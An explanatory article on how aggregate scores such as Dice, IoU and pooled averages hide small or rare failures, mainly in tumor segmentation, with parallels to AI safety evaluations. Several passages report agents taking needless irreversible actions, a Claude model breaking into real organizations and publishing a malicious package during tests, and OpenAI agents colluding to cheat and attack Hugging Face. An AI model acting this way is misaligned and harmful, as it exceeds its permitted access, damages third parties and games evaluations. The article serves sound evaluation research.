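# How aggregate metrics hide small and rare failures in AI safety evaluations

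## How many judgments become one score

An aggregate metric is one number computed from many separate judgments of what a system did. AI safety evaluations commonly report such numbers, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refused or the share of test runs in which an AI agent (a model that acts step by step through software tools) did something forbidden. A single number makes it easy to compare two systems or to set a limit that a model must meet before release. It also determines how much each kind of failure counts, and small or rare failures often count for very little. Medical imaging shows this effect clearly because each judgment concerns a definite spot in a picture.

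*Every Component Counts*, by Jaus, Seibold and colleagues, gives an example with three spheres of different sizes, which represent tumors in a body scan. The software has to mark every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) that belongs to a tumor. It finds the two larger spheres and misses the smallest. The prediction gets 98% on the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the prediction and the correct answer across the whole image. If each tumor instead gets its own Dice score and all three count equally, the same prediction gets 66%, the average of two perfect scores and a zero.

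The spheres are an illustration, but real software shows a similar gap. Jaus and colleagues also tested nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, on AutoPET, a public collection of cancer scans with about ten metastases per patient. nnU-Net scored 67.5% on ordinary Dice and 47.4% when each tumor counted equally.

Both scores are correct, but ordinary Dice measures how well the software marked tumor tissue as a whole, while the per-tumor version measures how well it marked the average tumor. A doctor planning treatment needs to know about the missed tumor because, as Jaus and colleagues note, overlooking a small new lesion can significantly change the plan.

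### From judgments to a ranking

To produce a single score, an evaluator first chooses what to count as one unit, such as a voxel, lesion, image, prompt, step, run or conversation. The evaluator then chooses how to judge each unit and how much weight to give each judgment. Finally, the evaluator averages the weighted judgments for each system and ranks the systems by their averages.

Many judgments are a plain yes or no, which leaves four possible outcomes. Take a filter whose job is to flag harmful prompts. A harmful prompt that it flags is a true positive (TP), and a harmful prompt that it lets through is a false negative (FN). A harmless prompt that it flags is a false positive (FP), and a harmless prompt that it leaves alone is a true negative (TN). Evaluators build their standard rates from these counts:

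- Recall, the share of true cases that the system finds: TP / (TP + FN)
- Precision, the share of alarms that are correct: TP / (TP + FP)
- False positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN)

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are harmful, and the filter flags 40 of the harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. Its precision is only about 30%, because 95 of the 135 prompts it flags are harmless. Its accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, is 89.5%. A filter that never flagged anything would reach 95% accuracy on this test with a recall of zero.

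The useless filter wins on accuracy because of the mix of prompts. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for a safety benchmark, points out that permissive models do well on tests of mostly safe items and cautious models do well on tests of mostly unsafe ones. Any score that merges the two kinds of error therefore gives some weight to a missed block relative to a needless one, whether or not anyone chose the weights on purpose.

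There are also two common ways to average. A pooled average (or micro-average) is taken over all units together, so large groups dominate. A per-group average (or macro-average) averages within each group and then across groups, so each group counts equally. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, gives an example with 100 observations in three classes. The classifier gets 80 right, so its pooled recall is 80%. But it finds only half of the cases in its weakest class, and its per-class average recall is 74.4%.

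Adding more pooled figures would not have exposed the weak class. Pooled precision and pooled F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) are also 80% here, because every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. The per-class average of 74.4% is closer to the weak class's 50%, but still far above it. A reader would need the separate class results to see where the errors are.

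The right average depends on its purpose. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), a pooled metric should respond only to whether predictions are right or wrong, so it depends on the mix of classes in the particular data set. A per-group metric has to respond to which class an error falls in.

### The weighting rule

All of these cases follow from a short piece of arithmetic. Let a score S be a weighted average of n parts, where part i has quality qᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one:

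S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

If the quality of part i drops by d and nothing else changes, the score S drops by wᵢ × d, so even a total failure in that part lowers the score by at most its weight, wᵢ.

A pooled average weights each group by its share of all units, while a per-group average with G groups gives each group a weight of 1/G. For example, a red-team test, in which testers try to provoke forbidden behavior, might have 1,000 prompts in ten categories, with only 20 prompts in one of them. If a model that used to pass every prompt now fails all 20, its pooled score falls by 2 percentage points and its per-category score falls by 10.

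The smallest sphere has a weight of one third in the per-tumor average, so missing it lowers that average by 33 points. If the software marked the other two spheres exactly, a Dice score of 98% implies that the missed one holds only about 4% of the tumor volume. Voxel recall is an average of the recall on each tumor, weighted by volume, so it would fall by the same 4 points. Dice is a ratio, and the sphere's weight is only a guide to how far it falls. It drops by about 2 points because missing a tumor shrinks its denominator as well as its numerator.

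A single score can also hide losses in one part of an evaluation when another part improves. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers added irrelevant context to tasks. Performance improved on some items and fell on others. These changes largely cancelled out in mean accuracy, even though performance on the worst-affected items fell substantially.

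Comparisons between systems also depend on the weights. System A scores higher than system B when the weighted sum of their differences, A's score minus B's on each part, is positive. If A is better on some parts and B on others, changing the weights can reverse their order without either system changing. This reversal is a ranking flip. It happened on the AutoPET scans with two of the models that Jaus and colleagues trained, UNETR and DynUNet. UNETR led by 41.6% to 33.5% on ordinary Dice, but DynUNet led by 30.5% to 28.0% when each tumor counted equally.

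### Three senses of "small", and severity

A failure can be small in different senses. It may take up few voxels of an image or few steps of a run, belong to a group with few items in the test set, or have a low prevalence, meaning that such cases are uncommon in real use. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a framework for choosing metrics in biomedical imaging, distinguishes at least two of these senses. Its checklist treats the size of structures relative to the image grid as a property of the target, and class imbalance as a property of the data set.

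A failure that is small in extent has little effect on the score for a single item, as with the missed sphere, and a group with few test items has little effect on the average over all items. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that has high overall accuracy but consistently fails to detect a rare but aggressive cancer subtype. Researchers call this problem hidden stratification.

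A test score depends on the test set, so how rarely a failure occurs in real use doesn't affect it. That rarity matters when someone uses the score to predict what will happen after release. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs from a "safe" model are in many cases rare but would still occur at the scale of deployment. A failure that occurs once in a million responses would occur about a hundred times in a hundred million.

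One of the three senses can apply without the others. Attacks may make up half the prompts in a safety benchmark but only a tiny part of real traffic. A test may also include just five prompts in a language that a tenth of the chatbot's users speak.

Severity is how much harm a failure does, and none of the three senses measures it. Jaus and colleagues give every tumor equal weight because, in the clinical assessment of such scans, a tumor's size is uncorrelated with its clinical relevance. Equal weights still don't measure severity, because they are based on the assumption that the tumors matter equally. That assumption may be reasonable for metastases, but it is much less so for an AI agent's mistakes, where one run may leave a stray file behind and another may delete a customer's records.

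Task success also does not show how severe an agent's failures were. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a safety audit of agent runs that flagged 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Many came late in a long run, when the agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going. An evaluation that checks only whether the agent solved the task can score such a run as a success.

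A serious failure can be rare across runs and take up only a small part of the run in which it occurs. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a Claude model broke into the systems of real organizations. Counting only those six runs as failures gives a pass rate of 99.996%. In Anthropic's later, fuller assessment, the worst of these runs has 1,881 actions. The model published a malicious software package, which outside machines then installed, between roughly actions 1,395 and 1,450, or 3% of the run. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use but still calls the incidents serious.

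The later assessment also shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the total came to seven runs. Seven in 481 million is nearly 3,000 times lower than six in 141,006. The rate fell because the larger pool mostly held transcripts of other kinds of work, not because the models had become 3,000 times safer.

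### Lesions and incidents

Medical images and agent evaluations have a similar layered structure, so what imaging researchers know about how aggregating scores over voxels can hide lesions may also apply to incidents in agent evaluations when scores are aggregated over steps.

| In imaging | In agent evaluation | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Step: one action and its result | Both are easy to count, but a step's meaning depends on the steps before it |
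| Lesion | Incident: one harmful event | A lesion has a boundary that software can compute; an incident has no agreed one |
| Patient | Run: one attempt at a task | A lesion lies within one patient; an incident can spread over many runs |

The middle row is the weakest point of this analogy. Jaus and colleagues count two voxels as connected if they touch at a face, an edge or a corner. With that rule, a program can split any reference image into connected regions, called components, and evaluators usually treat each one as a single lesion. No such rule exists for separating incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two unsolved questions: when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. Existing definitions also differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, an intergovernmental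 body, requires it in its definition, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near misses.

Researchers who count AI incidents rely on conventions to decide what counts as one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as a single incident and includes later lawsuits and recalls in it. When in doubt, it keeps records separate because a missed merge leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merge erases an incident. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of the same event may be counted as a new one, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out. Some harms don't fit any such rule. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes incidents that are ongoing or that form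 a series with no clear breaks.

How runs are grouped into incidents changes how much each case weighs in the score. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July review attacked the same organization, and Anthropic counted them as one incident out of three. That organization's case therefore has a weight of two thirds if the unit is the run and one third if it is the incident. The difference is larger for the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that 700 agents joined the attack, out of about 1,200 that had been helping one another cheat through a shared message board. The attack could count as one incident or 700. Imaging has no equivalent problem, because each lesion belongs to one patient.

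Evaluators also have to decide how to combine verdicts on steps into a verdict on a run. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if at least one executed action violates a safety criterion, so one violation in a thousand steps is enough. The weighting rule applies only when the evaluator averages over runs.

The analogy with medical imaging fails most completely when no single step is wrong. A missed lesion always means missed voxels, so even a score dominated by large tumors drops a little. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each action looks safe on its own, but together they leak data. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 agent runs, also criticizes evaluations that judge each action in isolation and so miss risk that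 builds up over a run. If every step passes, any weighted average of the steps is 100%, and the leak can lower the score only if the evaluator judges the sequence as a whole.

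## How overlap scores weight lesions by volume

Dice and IoU, the two most common scores for marking regions in an image, both compare two sets of voxels. One is the prediction P, the voxels that the software marked. The other is the reference S, the voxels that human experts marked. If |P| is the number of voxels in P, P ∩ S the voxels in both sets and P ∪ S the voxels in at least one of them, then:

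Dice = 2 × |P ∩ S| / (|P| + |S|)

IoU = |P ∩ S| / |P ∪ S|

Both scores run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (an exact match). They are related by Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so on a single image they always rank two predictions in the same order. Neither formula includes the number of lesions. Every voxel counts equally, so each lesion counts in proportion to its volume.

Suppose a scan has three lesions of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 voxels, or 11,100 in total. If the software marks the first two exactly and misses the smallest, Dice is 2 × 11,000 / (11,000 + 11,100) = 0.995. If it misses the two smaller lesions, Dice is still 0.948. IoU is a little lower in these two cases, at 0.991 and 0.901. But if the software marks the two smaller lesions exactly and misses the largest, Dice drops to 0.180.

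More generally, suppose a prediction is perfect except for missed lesions that make up a share m of the tumor volume. IoU is then 1 − m and Dice is 1 − m/(2 − m), so for small m Dice falls by about half of m. Dice stays above 0.90 until the missed share reaches about 18%. A program could mark a 10,000-voxel lesion exactly, miss 22 lesions of 100 voxels each, and still get a Dice score of 0.901.

A slightly wrong outline of a large lesion can lower Dice more than missing two small lesions does. Suppose the three lesions are balls and the software finds all of them, but its outline of the largest is one voxel too tight all the way around. The outline leaves out about 2,080 voxels and Dice falls to 0.897, compared with 0.948 for missing the two smaller lesions completely. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2021) gives a similar example in which one prediction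 outlines a single structure very accurately and misses two others, while a second roughly covers all three. The first gets the higher Dice score, although the second would be much more valuable to a doctor looking for tumors.

### Small lesions scored on their own

A second size effect runs in the opposite direction and is easy to confuse with the first. When an evaluator scores each structure separately, one wrong voxel lowers a small structure's score far more than a large one's. Missing one voxel reduces a perfect Dice score of 1 to 0.947 for a 10-voxel lesion, but only to 0.99995 for a 10,000-voxel lesion.

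This makes the scores of small structures low and unstable. Reinke and colleagues consider this sensitivity a problem because the correct outline is often unknown and experts draw it differently, so a difference of a few pixels should not change a score so much. The table shows both effects for the three lesions above, again treated as balls.

| Lesion size (voxels) | Share of tumor volume | Whole-image Dice if the software misses it | Whole-image Dice if its outline is one voxel too tight | The lesion's own Dice with that outline |
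|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 0.180 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.742 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.435 |

Missing the smallest lesion completely lowers the whole-image score by 0.005. When that lesion is scored on its own, an outline that is off by a single voxel gets only 0.435.

The first effect applies when the evaluator pools the voxels of all lesions into one ratio, and the second applies when they score each lesion separately and then average the scores.

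Many evaluations compute Dice for each patient and then average over patients. Large lesions then outweigh small ones within a patient, but a patient whose only lesion is tiny counts as much as one with a huge tumor. In an example from Reinke and colleagues, three images contain a large structure and a fourth contains a small one. The average Dice is 0.82, which hides a much lower score on the small structure. Reinke and colleagues recommend grouping structures by size and averaging the scores in each group separately.

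Volume weighting only matters when several lesions are scored together. Jaus and colleagues also tested models on HECKTOR, a collection of head and neck cancer scans with about two tumors per patient, compared with ten in AutoPET. DynUNet scored 78.7% on HECKTOR, both on ordinary Dice and when each tumor counted equally. Each of the other models tested on it also had two scores within 0.1 points of each other.

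*Effect of Anatomic Contextual Information on the Performance*, a study of brain metastasis detection on 100 test scans, reports a median Dice of 0.75 per scan and 0.32 per lesion for the same model. Some of that gap may come from missed lesions and some from imprecise outlines of small ones. Readers can't tell how much comes from each without a count of detected lesions by size.

### Why boundary scores do not escape

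Other scores compare the surfaces of the two regions instead of their volumes. Surface Dice is the share of all points on the two surfaces that lie within a set tolerance of the other surface. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point on either surface to the nearest point on the other. A single stray voxel can determine that maximum, so researchers often report the 95th percentile of the distances (HD95) instead.

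Surface Dice weights lesions by surface area, which favors large lesions less than weighting by volume does. The 10,000-voxel ball has 100 times the volume of the 100-voxel ball but only about 22 times its surface. The smallest of the three lesions holds 3.7% of the total surface, compared with 0.9% of the volume. If the lesions lie far apart, surface Dice is 0.981 when the software misses the smallest lesion and 0.884 when it misses both smaller ones. Jaus and colleagues found the same pattern with their three spheres. Shifting the predicted outline of the largest sphere lowered surface Dice significantly, while shifting that of the smallest barely changed it.

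Missing a small lesion can leave HD95 unchanged. The missed 100-voxel lesion holds less than 5% of the surface points, so all of its distances fall in the top 5%, which HD95 excludes. With the other two lesions marked exactly, HD95 is zero, a perfect score. If the software also misses the 1,000-voxel lesion, the missed lesions hold about 21% of the surface points, and HD95 rises to the distance between lesions, which may be several centimeters.

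The full Hausdorff distance does reflect a missed small lesion, because it measures the largest error. But smaller errors elsewhere then have no effect. When Jaus and colleagues enlarged the outlines of more and more tumors in AutoPET scans, the Hausdorff score stayed constant.

Boundary scores reduce the instability of small-lesion scores. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of deep learning‐based methods for automatic detection and segmentation*, tested eight models on 2,302 brain metastases in 372 patients and examined how lesion size affected outline quality in three of the models. The average Dice per lesion was about 0.4 for metastases under 3 mm in diameter and above 0.75 for those over 12 mm. Surface Dice, a boundary score, stayed above 0.85 per lesion at every size.

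That steady 0.85 is weaker evidence about small lesions than it seems. Xu and colleagues used a tolerance of 1 mm, which is generous for a lesion 3 mm across. If a model predicts a ball 1 mm across in the center of that lesion, the ball's whole surface is within the tolerance, so the prediction gets a perfect surface Dice. Yet it covers only 1/27 of the lesion's volume, and its ordinary Dice is 0.07. The average must also leave out missed lesions, because all eight models missed about half or more of the metastases under 3 mm, and an average that counted each miss as zero could not have reached 0.85.

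### Deleting the smallest lesions

Jaus and colleagues measured volume weighting on real lesion sizes by running a simulation on the AutoPET scans. They started with a perfect prediction for every patient, then deleted the smallest metastasis from it, then the two smallest, and so on up to ten. At each step they included only patients with at least that many metastases, and they plotted the median score with the 25th and 75th percentiles.

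Even after Jaus and colleagues deleted the ten smallest metastases, standard Dice and surface Dice barely changed. Deleting the largest metastases instead lowered both scores far more. Scores that weighted each metastasis equally fell similarly in both cases.

The simulation isolates the effect of volume weighting, but its result for ten deletions describes patients with many tumors. A patient with exactly ten metastases would have none left in the prediction and would score zero. The median could stay high only because most patients in that group had more than ten metastases, and their ten smallest held very little of the total tumor volume.

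Mun, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, ran the same kind of test on ordinary photographs. They started with a perfect prediction for PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and removed the dogs one at a time, from smallest to largest. The standard score hardly fell as they removed the small dogs, then dropped quickly once they reached the large ones.

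### The same bias in ordinary scenes

The standard score in that test was mean IoU, which is also the usual score for software that labels every pixel of a street scene or photograph. For each class, such as "car" or "dog", the evaluator counts true positive, false positive and false negative pixels over all images in the data set and computes a single ratio:

IoU of a class = total TP / (total TP + total FP + total FN)

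Mean IoU averages these ratios over the classes, with equal weight for each class. Within a class, however, it pools the pixels from all objects, so an object's weight depends on how many pixels it fills.

These sizes can differ greatly. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) shows two cars from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs. The front wheel of the nearby car fills about 600,000 pixels, while the whole distant car fills about 1,000. A program that misses the entire distant car loses about as many pixels as one that misses 1/600 of the nearby wheel.

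Wang and colleagues propose versions of mean IoU that pool fewer pixels. The image-level versions compute a separate IoU for each class in each image and then average, so the pixels of a distant truck in one photograph are no longer pooled with those of a nearby truck in another. Within a photograph, large objects still outweigh small ones of the same class. If the evaluator first averages over classes within each image, classes that appear in many images get more weight. Averaging first over images within each class avoids this.

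The instance-level version gives each object its own IoU, which requires labels that separate individual objects. It is still an approximation because pixels wrongly marked as truck, unlike missed pixels, don't belong to any particular truck. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the false positives in an image among its trucks in proportion to their size. In their experiments, this version and the image-level score averaged by class usually gave very similar results.

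The choice between dataset-level and image-level IoU can change how serious a weakness looks. On trucks in Cityscapes, another street-scene collection, UNet scored 65.6% on dataset-level IoU and DeepLabV3 scored 81.5%. On image-level IoU they were nearly equal, at 53.0% and 53.9%. According to Wang and colleagues, UNet does poorly on trucks close to the camera, which fill a large share of all truck pixels, but can identify small objects. The dataset-level score therefore made a weakness on a few very large trucks look like a weakness on trucks in general.

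This bias affected the models' scores more than their ranking. When Wang and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average place across ten data sets, none of them medical, switching from dataset-level to image-level IoU changed the order only slightly. They also averaged the scores of only the worst 1% of images for each class, which gave much lower results. On the PASCAL Context data set, every model scored 0% by this measure, although the models' image-level averages ranged from 46.0% to 60.2%.

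Mean IoU can also hide an improvement. Mun and colleagues point out that the usual training objective, like the score, weights all pixels equally, so models learn to favor large objects. They retrained the DeepLabV2 model with extra weight on the pixels of small objects. Its score on objects of fewer than 32 × 32 pixels rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, while its mean IoU fell from 77.8% to 77.5%. A developer who looked only at mean IoU would have rejected the change. Mun and colleagues then added a term that preserved what the model had learned about large objects, and both scores rose above their original values.

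### How often real models miss small lesions

The low weight of small lesions matters more because models find them less reliably than large ones. Basit, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models*, tested five models on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibers. Small lesions are especially important in this disease because they may be the only visible sign of it at an early stage.

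The study used two public data sets, MSSEG-1 with 24 test scans and MSLesSeg with 22. Basit and colleagues sorted the lesions into four size groups and computed recall for each group. On MSLesSeg, every model's recall rose steadily with size:

| Model | Very small (up to 10 voxels) | Small (10–100) | Medium (100–400) | Large (over 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
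| SegResNet | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| LST-AI | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| SAMSEG | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The best model, nnU-Net, detected 88% of the large lesions and 5% of the very small ones. Results on MSSEG-1 were similar, with no model above 0.11 for very small lesions. Detection rose less consistently with lesion size there, as LST-AI detected 45% of the small lesions but only 38% of the medium ones. A whole-image score barely reflects such failures. On two MSSEG-1 scans that Basit and colleagues examined in detail, nnU-Net had a Dice score of around 0.78, but the lesions it missed were concentrated among the small ones.

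The 5% figure probably exaggerates how often the model overlooked very small lesions. Basit and colleagues counted a lesion as found only if its IoU with a predicted lesion was above 0.35. This rule brings the second size effect into the recall figure, because the threshold is much harder to meet for a tiny lesion than for a large one. Suppose a lesion is a 2 × 2 × 2 cube of voxels and the software marks a cube of the same size one voxel to the side. The two share 4 voxels out of 12, an IoU of 0.33, so the lesion counts as missed and the prediction counts as a false alarm. A 10 × 10 × 10 cube with the same shift has an IoU of 0.82 and counts as found.

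Small lesions are still harder to find under a more lenient rule. Xu and colleagues counted a brain metastasis as detected if the prediction overlapped it at all. Their most sensitive model, U-Mamba (Bot), found 50.5% of metastases under 3 mm in diameter, 79.7% of those from 3 to 6 mm and 88.5% of those from 6 to 9 mm. The weakest model, UNETR, found 29% of those under 3 mm. Every model found more than 93% of the larger metastases. The disease and the scans differ from those in the multiple sclerosis study, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much of the 5% is due to the matching rule.

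Even when recall counts every lesion equally, it can hide failures on the smallest ones. U-Mamba (Bot) found 79.6% of all metastases in the test but missed about half of those under 3 mm, which made up a fifth of the total. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the public scans they used for training generally have lower resolution than the hospital's own.

The 2023 brain metastasis challenge, BraTS-METS, tested competing teams' programs on 59 scans that the teams had not seen and found a similar decline. *The Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Moawad, Janas and colleagues, 2024) reports that every program had lower Dice scores and detection rates for smaller tumors, particularly those below 100 cubic millimeters. That is 100 voxels at the challenge's resolution, or a ball just under 6 mm across.

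Tumors of that size are common. The median volume of the contrast-enhancing tumor regions, which light up after an injection of dye, was 132 cubic millimeters in the test set and 65 in the training set. Moawad and colleagues calculated a running average that started with the smallest tumors and added larger ones. Each point on their curves therefore combines all tumors up to that size, so 100 cubic millimeters isn't a sharp threshold.

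The winning program detected 76% of the enhancing tumors but had a sensitivity (recall) of 90%. Volume weighting would explain why the sensitivity is higher if it was measured over voxels, because the missed tumors would then make up only a small part of the total volume.

Reference annotations are less reliable for the smallest lesions. Moawad and colleagues note that experts' measurements of brain metastases under 5 mm vary considerably. The challenge did not score lesions smaller than two voxels, because an annotator's stray mark could easily produce one. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from unreliable references. But many small lesions are real and have consequences for patients. Moawad and colleagues cite research on metastases that doctors missed on a first scan and recognized on that scan only after seeing a later one. Those under 3 mm, in particular, may go untreated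 until they show up on a later scan.

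## Scores that count each lesion, and their own blind spots

Researchers have developed ways to score each lesion separately so that large lesions don't dominate the result. An evaluator using these scores has to decide which part of a prediction belongs to which lesion, and how to treat predicted regions that belong to none. Each choice gives some errors little or no weight.

### One Dice score per lesion

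Jaus and colleagues call their per-tumor score CC-Dice, where CC stands for connected component. It takes four steps:

1. Split the reference into connected components, one per lesion.
2. Assign every voxel in the image, including healthy tissue, to the nearest lesion. This divides the image into K regions, R₁ to R_K, with one lesion in each.
3. Compute an ordinary Dice score within each region.
4. Average the K scores.

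CC-Dice = (1/K) × the sum over all regions k of Dice(P ∩ Rₖ, S ∩ Rₖ)

The table applies this to the three lesions of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 voxels. Lesion recall here is the share of lesions that the prediction touches at all.

| Prediction | Whole-image Dice | CC-Dice | Lesion recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the smallest lesion | 0.995 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Misses the two smaller lesions | 0.948 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
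| Misses the largest lesion | 0.180 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Finds all three, but every outline is one voxel too tight | 0.869 | 0.687 | 1 |
| Exact, plus a 100-voxel false alarm nearest the largest lesion | 0.996 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Exact, plus a 100-voxel false alarm nearest the smallest lesion | 0.996 | 0.889 | 1 |

CC-Dice and lesion recall both fall by a third when one of the three lesions is missed, whatever its size. But CC-Dice is almost the same for a prediction that misses the smallest lesion (0.667) as for one that finds all three with slightly tight outlines (0.687). Recall differs between these two predictions, but it doesn't measure how accurate the outlines are. A prediction of three voxels, one inside each lesion, would have perfect recall and a whole-image Dice of 0.0005.

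False alarms are a bigger problem for CC-Dice because they have no term of their own in the formula. A false alarm only lowers the Dice score of the region it falls in, and by less if the lesion there is large. The same 100-voxel false alarm lowers the score by 0.111 near the smallest lesion and by 0.002 near the largest. *BiCC* (Bouteille, Jonske and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes CC-Dice as biased toward recall. Even so, when Jaus and colleagues inserted false tumors into perfect predictions on AutoPET scans, CC-Dice was generally more sensitive to them than ordinary Dice.

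CC-Dice has no regions to average on a scan without lesions. Bouteille and colleagues leave such scans out of the score and report the number of false alarms on them separately.

### The BraTS rules

The BraTS challenges, a series of competitions in brain tumor segmentation, do give false alarms a score of their own. Under the 2023 rules, published by the organizers Saluja, Rudie and Baid, every missed lesion and every false alarm gets a Dice score of zero. The score for a scan is the average:

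Lesion-wise Dice = (sum of the Dice scores of all reference lesions) / (TP + FN + FP)

Here TP, FN and FP count lesions instead of voxels. If a model marks three lesions exactly and adds one false alarm, its score drops from 1 to 0.75, even if the false alarm is a single voxel.

The penalty is even harsher for boundary distance. The 2023 rules set the HD95 of each missed lesion or false alarm to 374 mm, about the length of the image's diagonal. The one false alarm would raise the scan's average HD95 from 0 to 93.5 mm, so the average can depend more on the number of detection errors than on how well the outlines fit.

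To keep annotators' stray marks from costing teams points, BraTS ignores reference lesions below a minimum volume. It also dilates (slightly enlarges) the reference outlines before splitting them into lesions, so that a fragment close to a lesion becomes part of it. The enlarged outlines only determine the grouping, and the Dice scores use the original voxels. Both settings depend on the tumor type, and BraTS revised several of them in 2024:

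| Tumor type | Minimum volume, 2023 (mm³) | Minimum volume, 2024 (mm³) | Dilation setting, 2023 | Dilation setting, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult glioma | 50 | 20, or 10 for enhancing tumor | 3 | 3, or 5 for some tissues |
| Glioma, sub-Saharan Africa | 50 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| Pediatric tumors | 50 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Meningioma | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Brain metastases | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Lesions below the minimum volume don't count toward the score. Saluja and colleagues explain that regions this small are not part of the disease in gliomas and meningiomas, but metastases can be that small. In the BraTS metastasis data that Bouteille and colleagues used, the median tumor volume was 43 mm³, so applying the same 50 mm³ minimum would exclude more than half of the tumors. According to *Region-Wise Logit Fusion and Utility-Gated Refinement for Brain Metastasis Segmentation* (2026), the current metastasis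 challenge defines components under 27 mm³ as small targets and evaluates their detection separately.

Under the 2023 cutoff, a model neither gained nor lost by marking a real 40-voxel fragment of a glioma, but a false alarm of any size counted against it. In 2024 BraTS began to dilate the predictions as well, to avoid penalizing more sensitive models for small false alarms. It also stopped counting false alarms in the meningioma challenge, which used radiotherapy scans that year.

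Dilation can bring volume weighting back. If the enlarged outlines of the 100-voxel and 10,000-voxel lesions touch, the two count as a single lesion. Missing the smaller one then lowers the lesion-wise Dice to 0.998 instead of 0.667. Moawad and colleagues say that the metastasis challenge dilates by only one voxel to avoid combining small metastases.

Predicted regions can merge too. In BraTS, a single shared voxel can be enough for a match, so one predicted region can match two lesions. If a model marks two 1,000-voxel lesions exactly but joins them with a thin bridge of voxels, the merged region has about 2,000 voxels, and its Dice score against each lesion is only about 0.667. Jaus and colleagues saw such sudden drops when they gradually enlarged the predictions for three equal spheres. CC-Dice would barely change, because it divides the merged region between the two lesions.

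Scores with the same name may also use different settings. *Automated Detection of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions on 7-tesla MRI* (2026) uses the BraTS 2023 framework but dilates both masks by two voxels and ignores lesions under five voxels. None of the 2023 challenges used that combination, so the paper's lesion-wise Dice isn't directly comparable with theirs.

Zeros for missed and false lesions can pull a team's average far below its median. *Analysis of the BraTS 2023 Intracranial Meningioma Segmentation Challenge* (LaBella, Baid and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team had a median lesion-wise Dice of 0.976 for enhancing tumor and an average of 0.899. The median reflects a typical scan and shows little about the scans where the model did badly. LaBella and colleagues also warn that evaluators may disagree about where one lesion ends and the next begins.

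### When a match depends on a threshold

Lesion F1 applies the F1 score to whole lesions. It leaves out the quality of the outlines and only counts detections:

Lesion F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The result depends on how much overlap counts as a match. Bouteille and colleagues require an IoU above 0.1, and Basit and colleagues require more than 0.35. Suppose a model marks the two larger lesions exactly but draws the outline of the 100-voxel lesion one voxel too tight, which gives an IoU of 0.28. The model's lesion F1 is 1 with the 0.1 threshold but 0.667 with the 0.35 threshold, because the small lesion then counts as missed and the prediction for it as a false alarm.

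Panoptic quality (PQ) combines detection and outlines in one number. It multiplies lesion F1 by the average IoU of the matched lesions, which simplifies to:

PQ = (sum of the IoUs of all matches) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

A predicted region matches a lesion only if their IoU is above 0.5. Because predicted regions can't overlap one another, this threshold ensures that no lesion matches more than one of them. *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018), which introduced PQ, compared human annotators' outlines and found that fewer than 16% of matched objects had an IoU below 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 made relatively little difference to PQ.

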